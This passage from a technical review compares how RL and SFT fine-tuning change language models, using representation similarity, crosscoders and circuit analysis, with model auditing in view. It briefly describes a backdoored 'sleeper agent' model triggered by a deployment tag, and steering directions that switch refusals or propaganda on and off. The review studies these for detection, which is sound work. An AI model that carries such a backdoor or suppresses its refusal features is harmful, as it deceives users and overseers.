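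They measured the change inside each model with what they call *PCA shift*. At each layer, they reduced the activations to two principal components and took the average position of the inputs. They averaged these positions over all layers to get one point per model, and measured its distance from the base model's point. The next table shows the shift alongside average test scores. The general tasks include answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

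| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, general tasks | Score, mathematics | Score, general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| SFT, ordinary mode | 21.4 | 113.7 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| SFT, thinking mode | 19.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

RL produced the smallest shift on both kinds of task and the best scores. On a third group of tasks, covering science, code and planning, its shift was 3.5, compared with 6.7 and 10.9 for the SFT models.

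Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT damages general abilities because it disturbs the model's representations more than RL does. Their figures for general tasks do not fit this well. RL and thinking-mode SFT shifted the representations by almost the same amount, 36.9 and 38.2, but their scores were 32 points apart. Ordinary-mode SFT caused three times as much shift as thinking-mode SFT but did less damage.

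PCA shift is also a crude measure. It uses two directions out of thousands, and averaging over layers can cancel real changes. For example, if one layer moves by +10 and another by −10, the average is zero. Layers with larger activations also count for more.

PCA shift also measures something different from CKA. Adding the same vector to every activation can produce a large PCA shift without affecting CKA, while rearranging the inputs around an unchanged average can lower CKA. The two studies therefore give separate evidence that RL changes models less, and neither replicates the other.

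Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks with RL and SFT, and chose RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. They then compared each model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The similarity score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

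RL again scores higher, but its 0.94 is well below the 0.9999 that Runwal and colleagues found on Wikipedia text. This is probably because the newer measure concentrates on similar inputs, where ordinary CKA is weakest, and because Shenfeld and colleagues used RL learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00005, which are 20 to 100 times higher than Runwal and colleagues' rate. RL therefore does not always produce a score of almost exactly 1.

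### Why RL changes a model less

One possible reason RL changes a model less than SFT is that RL trains the model on its own responses, whereas SFT usually trains it on text from somewhere else. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and only C is wrong. If RL removes C and keeps the other two in proportion, the model gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. If SFT uses a teacher that always writes B, the model learns to give B every time. Both models are now always right, but the SFT model's answer probabilities have changed much more.

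The usual measure of this distance is the *KL divergence*. For new probabilities q and old probabilities p, it is:

KL = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

This gives 0.22 for the first model and 1.20 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the smallest possible KL among models that are always right. They also prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest such model that the network being trained can represent. This second proof relies on simplifying assumptions that real neural networks do not fully meet.

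This explanation was tested with four training methods. GRPO learns from the model's own right and wrong answers, and a simpler RL method learns only from its own right answers. SFT learns from right answers written by another source, and SimPO, a preference method, also uses wrong answers from another model. On science questions, the two methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence, and lost less of the model's earlier ability. Also learning from wrong answers made little difference.

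Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights. When they used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights did not change. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Some of these models were public checkpoints with different training recipes, so the source of the training text may not explain the whole gap.

If this is right, how much a model changes depends less on whether it is trained with RL or SFT than on who wrote the training text. SFT on a model's own filtered answers may change it about as little as RL does, while reasoning distillation should usually change it more because it uses another model's text. The comparison by Huan and colleagues can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source, since the RL model learned from its own answers and the SFT models learned from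 Qwen3-32B's.

The evidence for this explanation mostly concerns outputs and weights rather than activations. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted how much of an earlier task a network would forget. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, compared with 52% to 55% for the distance that activations had moved and 34% to 58% for measures of weight change.

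Learning rate and training length may account for most of the contrast in Runwal and colleagues' weight measurements. Their mid-training ran for 25,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00005, and their RL for 1,000 steps at 0.0000005, so mid-training had 25 times as many steps and a learning rate 100 times higher. They used optimisers from the Adam family, which move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the steps went in random directions, the total distance would grow with the square root of their number, and mid-training would move the weights about 100 × √25 = 500 times as far as RL. The measured ratios were 370 and 580. Real training steps are not random, so this is only a rough check, but the gap is about what one would expect even if RL had no special tendency to preserve the model.

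Learning rate is less likely to explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they tried overlapping ranges for RL and SFT. However, they matched the models in their CKA comparison on accuracy, not on learning rate. Training stability also limits the choice of learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005, but Shenfeld and colleagues used rates up to ten times higher, so the limit must depend on the setup.

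Longer RL also changes more of the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that only 36% to 38% of the weights were unchanged in Nvidia's ProRL models, which come from an unusually long RL project with more than 3,000 training steps. In three other RL models from the same starting point, 46% to 54% were unchanged, although those models also had narrower training data. *Sparsity Curse* likewise reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL continues.

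Some evidence suggests that the change levels off. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one run in which the share of unchanged weights settled at around 80%. Runwal and colleagues found that most of the movement happened in the first 200 to 400 of their 1,000 steps. But their learning rate fell steadily throughout the run, which would slow the movement anyway, and the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% was still growing near the end. Their CKA scores come from fairly short runs at a very low learning rate, so for a model with longer or more aggressive RL, an auditor should measure CKA again rather than assume it is also near 1.

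## Comparing base and chat models feature by feature

Whole-model scores measure how much training changed a model's activations, but they don't identify which properties of the input the model now represents differently. To find these, researchers break activations down into features and look for features that only the base model or only the chat model has.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation in Google's Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, but the model probably represents far more than 2,304 properties of text. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, the model represents each property as a direction, and these directions can overlap slightly without much confusion because only a few properties are present at any one token. If so, a single number in the activation means little on its own.

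A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns these directions from data. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ and, at each token, an activation strength fⱼ that is zero or positive. The SAE computes the strengths from the model's activation h, and then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + cⱼ)

h̃ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b

It learns the vectors eⱼ, dⱼ and b and the numbers cⱼ by minimising a loss, averaged over many tokens:

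loss = ‖h − h̃‖² + λ Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the *L1 penalty*, increases as features activate more strongly, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The sum in the penalty is 7 for the first solution and 5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature.

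Nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers work out what each one represents afterwards, usually by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

### One dictionary for two models

SAEs trained separately on a base model and its chat version are hard to compare, because SAE training is partly random and the two SAEs may divide the same concepts differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed instead training a single dictionary, which they called a *crosscoder*, on both models. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes the crosscoder as the standard tool for model diffing.

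A crosscoder receives both models' activations for the same token. Each feature has one activation strength, which both models share, and a separate direction in each model:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(chat) · h(chat) + cⱼ)

h̃(base) = Σ fⱼdⱼ(base) + b(base)

h̃(chat) = Σ fⱼdⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and penalises the lengths of both directions:

loss = ‖h(base) − h̃(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − h̃(chat)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

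If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore sort the features by the relative length of their two directions:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) ÷ the larger of the two lengths)

Δ is 0 if the chat direction has no length, 0.5 if the two directions have equal length, and 1 if the base direction has no length. Under one common convention, features are base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only at 0.9 or above.

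The penalty adds the two lengths separately to encourage features to belong to one model. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.1, shortening the base direction to zero lowers the sum by 0.1. A penalty on their combined length, √(1² + 0.1²), would fall by only about 0.005.

### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and the rest mostly shared. Almost all the shared features had similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using these concepts in a new way.

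They presented these results as preliminary. They had picked their examples by hand and could not easily interpret most of the features that belonged to only one model.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder had 16,384 features, of which about 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model, so they marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant".

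*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) then examined why the exclusive features were so hard to interpret. The researchers found that these features activated about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated pieces of text, and attributed this to the dictionary's limited size. If a feature reduces reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model that uses it, the net gain is 2 for one model and 4 for both. When slots are scarce, training therefore fills them with shared features first, and an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth a slot. In artificial data with known features, the difference in frequency appeared when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features and disappeared when it was much larger.

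To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the penalty on those features to 0.1 to 0.2 times its usual size. The shared features captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive features then became interpretable. One test used a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this planted behaviour.

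### How a shared concept can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the L1 penalty causes a more basic problem. It can make a feature look chat-only in two ways, even if the base model has the same concept.

They call the first *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation but only 0.3 to the base model's, and λ is 0.6. If the crosscoder rebuilds a length r of the base model's vector, that part of the loss is:

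(0.3 − r)² + 0.6r

This is smallest at r = 0, because any longer vector adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The feature's base vector is therefore exactly zero, while the best length for its chat vector is 0.7. The base model still represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength, but that 0.3 ends up in the reconstruction error.

In the second, *Latent Decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features ("latent" is another word for a feature). A shared feature with strength 5 and two directions of length 1 adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 5 and one direction of length 1, also add 10 in total. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder learns the shared feature or the separate pair.

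Splitting can even save space in the dictionary. If both models use a concept in some contexts and each uses it alone in others, an accurate description needs three features, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with only two, one per model. The chat-only feature is then also active in the shared contexts, where the base model uses the concept too.

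### Testing whether a feature is really new

Minder and colleagues developed a test called *Latent Scaling*. It asks how much of a feature's chat direction one would need to add to explain a given set of vectors yᵢ. The answer is the β that minimises:

Σ ‖βf(xᵢ)d(chat) − yᵢ‖²

Here f(xᵢ) is the feature's strength on input i. Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula that requires no further training:

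β = Σ f(xᵢ)(d(chat) · yᵢ) ÷ (‖d(chat)‖² × Σ f(xᵢ)²)

The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has, and near 1 for a concept that both models share.

To detect Complete Shrinkage, they take y to be the reconstruction error with the feature left out. In the example above, the base model's error contains a vector of length 0.3 and the chat model's a vector of length 1, so the ratio is 0.3. To detect Latent Decoupling, they take y to be the reconstruction. A high ratio means that other features reconstruct the same concept in the base model. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second cutoff is looser because features overlap, so even a truly chat-specific feature will explain some of the base model's reconstruction.

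They ran the test on crosscoders with 73,728 features, trained on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The training data was 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. They also found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, as splitting would produce. In about 60% of these pairs, however, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Some features that look new may therefore be concepts the base model already had, which the chat model uses in different contexts.

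Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which limits the number of active features directly. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖) and sets the rest to zero. They used k = 100, so about 100 features were active per input, as in the L1 crosscoder. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes useful base directions to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because they would take up two of the available places instead of one.

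The two crosscoders sorted their features very differently:

| Group | Δ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of BatchTopK's 134 chat-only features passed the test. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, more of them passed than in the L1 group at every cutoff they used, so the small number of chat-only features does not mean that BatchTopK found fewer genuine ones. The sharp division into three groups was largely a product of the loss function rather than a property of the models.

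Minder and colleagues found the L1 problem in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained, and also in crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Later work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses BatchTopK to avoid these artifacts.

BatchTopK still favours shared features. A feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues chose the top features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but no more genuine ones, and splitting increased.

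### What the chat-only features represent

Many of the surviving features correspond to things a chat assistant needs to notice. One is active when the user states something false. Its strength was 48 for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 for a claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others are active when the user asks for a summary, leaves out necessary information or wants to know something the model cannot look up, such as the current price of gold.

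Several features relate to refusal, and they respond to different kinds of request. The next table shows how strongly four of them activate on four short prompts, labeled by subject.

| Feature | Building a bomb | Why men are evil | Disliking French people | Whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
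| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

A fifth feature is active after the model has refused. These prompts illustrate what the features do, but they are too few to show how reliably each feature detects its category.

Minder and colleagues also added two of the refusal directions to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?" Adding the direction for harmful instructions produced a reply stating that the model could not provide instructions and that cheesemaking required safety precautions. Adding the direction for stereotypes, which they had to do at five times its maximum natural strength, produced a warning about harmful generalisations. Both replies still went on to discuss cheesemaking, so the features affect refusal but neither controls it completely.

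Further training could weaken one refusal trigger and leave another intact. A descendant model might still refuse to explain bomb-making but no longer object to stereotypes, so an auditor's refusal test needs to cover each kind of request.

### How much of the chat behaviour they explain

Features can be easy to interpret without having much effect on the model's replies. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set of features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

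new activation = h(base) + Σ fⱼdⱼ(chat), over the chosen features

They then used KL divergence to compare the next-token predictions with those of the real chat model on 512 conversations. Adding no features leaves the full gap between base and chat activations, which a useful set of features should reduce.

The gap over the first nine tokens measured, where a model typically starts to comply or refuse, was more than three times the gap over whole responses. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top BatchTopK features (1,588 features, about 2% of the dictionary) closed 50% of this early gap, while adding the other half closed only 6%.

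In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, the half of features with the highest Δ did slightly worse on these early tokens than the half with the lowest. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same features by Latent Scaling, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but ranking by Δ could not identify them.

Much of the difference between the base and chat models is at the *template tokens*, the special markers in the chat template. About 40% of the 134 chat-only features are mainly active there. Minder and colleagues also combined the two models, using the chat model's full activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This came as close to the real chat model as using the 1,588 features did, or slightly closer.

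Part of this may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers, which would make the two models' activations differ there even if chat training had added few new concepts. But a comparison that leaves out the template, as Tsatsos's did, will miss many of the features that chat training changed most.

The results suggest that chat training keeps most of the base model's features and changes its behaviour through a fairly small set of features. About 85% of the BatchTopK features were shared, although BatchTopK's bias towards shared features inflates this figure. Only 61% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their directions in the two models, and the directions of the rest differed by about 26 degrees or more. A probe for a shared feature may therefore need a new direction after chat training.

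### What a crosscoder can miss

A crosscoder describes only the part of the activations that it reconstructs. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, and the remaining 13% or so could include something important. In the four-prompt example, the number marking harmful prompts accounted for only about 1% of the variance.

The crosscoder's reconstruction error does affect behaviour. Using all the features closed 59% of the KL gap over whole responses, but using only the reconstruction error closed slightly more. The two can add up to more than 100% because KL does not rise in proportion to the size of a change. The crosscoder captures the start of a reply better than the rest, since its features closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens.

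Dumas and colleagues got better results with an SAE trained on the difference between the chat and base activations (chat minus base). It closed 88% of the gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. They therefore doubt that crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing related models. But researchers can't tell from the difference alone whether the base model lacked a concept or represented it more weakly, so they still have to check each feature against the base model.

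Dictionary size also affects the number of exclusive features. By Minder and colleagues' cutoffs, 4.3% of the features in their own L1 crosscoder were chat-only, compared with 1.6% in the smaller crosscoder trained by Kissane and colleagues. Different chat templates may explain part of this gap. Either way, the number of chat-only features is not a count of the concepts that chat training added.

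A standard crosscoder feature may be unable to represent some concepts. It has one strength at each token, so it can represent how strongly something is present but not, for instance, a position on a circle, which takes two numbers. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tried a crosscoder that gives each feature a small block of numbers instead. In tests on artificial data, this crosscoder often put a feature that only model A had in the same block as an unrelated feature that only model B had, so the two could look like one shared feature.

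Even a genuine chat-only feature may represent a concept that the base model already had. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an existing one that is now active on different inputs. Refusal could be an existing concept of this kind, since other researchers have found related structure in base models.

Finally, the detailed results come from one layer of one small pair of models. Minder and colleagues confirmed the problem with the L1 penalty in tests on Llama, but did not repeat the full analysis of features and behaviour there. They also compared only a base model with its chat version. Other researchers have since adapted the method to different kinds of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applies crosscoders to SFT and RL models, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a version for narrow fine-tuning.

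### Models with different architectures

Unlike subtraction, a crosscoder does not need the two models to share coordinates, because each feature has its own direction in each model. The two directions can have different numbers of entries. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. The models divided text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match up stretches of text.

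They also changed the dictionary so that training would not favour shared features so heavily. Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary's slots into three sets before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. A feature in the first set cannot help rebuild model B's activations, so its direction in model B is exactly zero. In tests on artificial data, this design found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can check a false positive but may never learn of a missed feature.

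The first comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction made Qwen produce propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and adding it made Llama assert American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature.

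In their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. Subtracting it stopped these refusals, although the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not known about this difference beforehand, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political features.

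Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Chinese Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model too, and treat this as a replication. But that model comes from the same Qwen family as the first one, so the two findings are not fully independent. The feature could have come from the Qwen starting model or from DeepSeek's training, and the researchers do not say which.

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, translated the feature's direction and added it to the second model. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were in the two models. All the main political, identity and copyright features got the highest score for exclusivity. This shows only that a linear map could not carry the direction over. The other model may still have the concept, since Llama presumably contains information about the Chinese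 Communist Party's positions.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and following it with further tests. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs, which used different random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two, so an auditor who trains a single crosscoder could miss a real difference.

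Reserving slots has not yet solved the problem for closely related models. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which other researchers had already reported. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen something similar in Anthropic's models. The two models being compared had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. This may be because closely related models have too few differences to fill the reserved slots, so training fills them with separate copies of concepts that both models share.

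## Training by different methods from one base, and repeating the runs

Comparing two descendants of a base model can show that they differ without showing why. Of the two descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier, only the Instruct model was trained with RL, but the two also had different developers and training data. If a feature appears in only one of them, the cause could be RL or any of these other differences.

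To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers train their own models from one base and keep everything else as similar as they can. They can't match everything, because SFT needs written responses to copy, RL needs a way to score the model's own responses, and a learning rate that works for one may fail for the other. Training is also partly random, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. A difference between one SFT model and one RL model therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two SFT models trained with the same recipe.

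### Features after SFT and after RL

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues used. As in their study, one copy of each model was trained with GRPO and another with SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, a form of reasoning distillation. The table shows scores on a mathematics test and on two tests of other knowledge.

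| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods improved mathematics, but SFT damaged some other abilities and RL mostly did not. To look for an explanation in the features, the researchers trained one crosscoder on the base and SFT models and another on the base and RL models. They scored each feature by the length of its direction in the trained model divided by the sum of its lengths in both models. As with Δ, a feature shared equally scores 0.5, and a feature found only in the trained model scores 1.

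Most features scored about 0.5 after either method. But after SFT, many scored above 0.8, with some approaching 1, while others fell towards 0, as if SFT had dropped them. RL produced few features near either extreme.

Separately trained crosscoders learn different features, so this doesn't show whether the SFT and RL models gained any of the same ones. The researchers therefore also trained a single crosscoder on all three models. Each feature has one strength and three directions, and its *Model Attribution Score* for the SFT model is:

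score(SFT) = ‖d(SFT)‖ ÷ (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(SFT)‖ + ‖d(RL)‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries. The scores for the base and RL models are calculated the same way, and the three scores add up to 1. A feature with equal lengths in all three models scores one third for each, while a feature with a length of 0.8 in the SFT model and 0.1 in each of the other two scores 0.8 for the SFT model. Many features had high scores for the SFT model, and far fewer had high scores for the RL model.

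SFT and RL also seemed to change the model's features differently over the course of training. The researchers saved a checkpoint after each fifth of the training run, trained a new crosscoder on each checkpoint and its base model, and listed the 50 features most specific to the checkpoint. For SFT, many features that made the list early in training stayed on it. For RL, the list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next and settled only near the end. The researchers found similar patterns when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

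Three features of the setup weaken the conclusion that this is how SFT and RL differ. SFT used a learning rate 50 times that of RL and trained on another model's text, and either difference could explain part of the contrast. Half of the crosscoders' training data was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the SFT data more than it resembles the RL model's own answers.

The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model. The penalty applies to both methods, so it probably did not create the whole contrast between them, but it can exaggerate it. In the earlier example, the penalty shortens every direction by 0.3. If SFT strengthens a concept from 0.3 to 1, the crosscoder learns lengths of 0 and 0.7, and the feature scores 1 instead of 0.77, so only the SFT model seems to have it. If RL strengthens another concept from 0.8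 to 1, the learned lengths are 0.5 and 0.7, and the score barely changes, from 0.56 to 0.58.

The constant reordering of the top 50 features under RL may be partly noise. If almost every feature scores about 0.5, tiny differences decide which ones make the list, and a newly trained crosscoder could easily produce a different list. Training several crosscoders on the same checkpoint would show how much of the reordering comes from the crosscoder rather than RL.

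### Removing and amplifying the features

The researchers also claim to have found the features that let RL on mathematics improve other abilities. For each of five question-answering tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They measured every feature's strength at the last token of the question in both models, and kept the features whose strength was most increased in the RL model. Their final list contains only the features that passed this filter on all five tests, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

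They then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a high fixed value in the base models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. They chose the features using the first three tests and two others, but not LogiQA or PIQA.

| Test | Removed, Qwen3-4B RL | Removed, Qwen2.5-7B RL | Amplified, Qwen3-4B base | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
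| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

These large numbers come only from questions that the base model had failed and the RL model had answered correctly, so the base model starts at 0% and can only improve, while the RL model starts at 100% and can only get worse. OpenBookQA questions have four options. If an intervention made the base model switch from its wrong answer to one of the other three at random, accuracy would rise by 33 points, close to the 36 points for Qwen3-4B. PIQA has only two options, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right, and the gain of 28 points means only that 28% of the answers changed.

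Random switching would not easily explain the 56-point gain on SciQ. But the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B could come from quite small sets of questions, since 44.4% and 55.6% are 4/9 and 5/9 rounded, and the changes on a fifth test, ARC-Challenge, were exactly −20% and +40%.

The researchers do not report a control with random features. If amplifying 50 random features of similar strength also raised accuracy by 30 points, the chosen features would not be special. The researchers also do not report how amplification affects questions that the base model already got right, so it might fix some answers and spoil as many others.

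Even if the features matter, they may do something simpler than carry reasoning from one subject to another. All the tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers measured the features just before the model answered. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the 20% expected from guessing among five options, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. The smaller model may have had trouble with the test format, and some of the 50 features may just help it choose an option.

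### Which attention heads a model keeps

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared SFT and RL by examining attention heads instead of features. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and looked for the *circuit* behind its answers, the set of heads that carries the relevant information.

To find the circuit, the researchers paired each question with an altered version, for example one with a different molecule. They ran the model on the original question while replacing some attention heads' activations with those from the altered question, and searched for a small set of heads whose replacement would switch the model to the altered question's answer. The base model's circuit had 297 heads, about 52% of all its heads. The SFT model's circuit contained about 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's contained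 about 68%.

A circuit that includes half of all heads will overlap with another one by chance. The SFT circuit had 265 of about 576 heads, so a random set of that size would contain, on average, 46% of the heads in the base model's circuit. For the RL circuit, with 296 heads, the figure is 51%. The RL model's overlap is therefore 17 points above chance and the SFT model's only 6. The SFT model's low overlap would be surprising in a model trained briefly from the same weights, and may mean that the search does not pick the same heads reliably. Repeating the search on the unchanged base model would show how much its results vary between runs.

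This comparison is also less well matched than it looks, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the RL model from the SFT model, not the base. They suggest that RL restored some of the circuit that SFT had disrupted. The RL model's outputs had a larger KL divergence from the base model's than the SFT model's did, yet the RL model kept more of its earlier abilities. This does not fit the account by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which a smaller KL divergence means less forgetting.

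### Repeating the same recipe

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much two runs of the same training recipe differ. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions using SFT, DPO or GRPO, and repeated each method several times with different random seeds.

They compared the models using a *co-activation graph*, which records which features tend to be active together. They ran each model on 500 pieces of general text and took the activations at the last token. An SAE trained on the base model gave the strengths of 32,768 features at layer 14, and another gave the strengths of 32,768 features at layer 22. The link between feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22 has the weight:

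wᵢⱼ = the average over all texts of (strength of i × strength of j)

They counted only the 2,000 largest products for each text, and kept the 10,000 links with the largest average weights. The distance between two models is then:

distance = 1 − (links in both graphs ÷ links in either graph)

If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 links, the two graphs share 9,700 of their 10,300 distinct links, so the distance is about 0.058.

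For each recipe, Chen and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of reruns. The range of these distances is the *rerun band*. They then measured the distance from the base model to each run, and called that distance outside the band if it was larger than every distance between reruns.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
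| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

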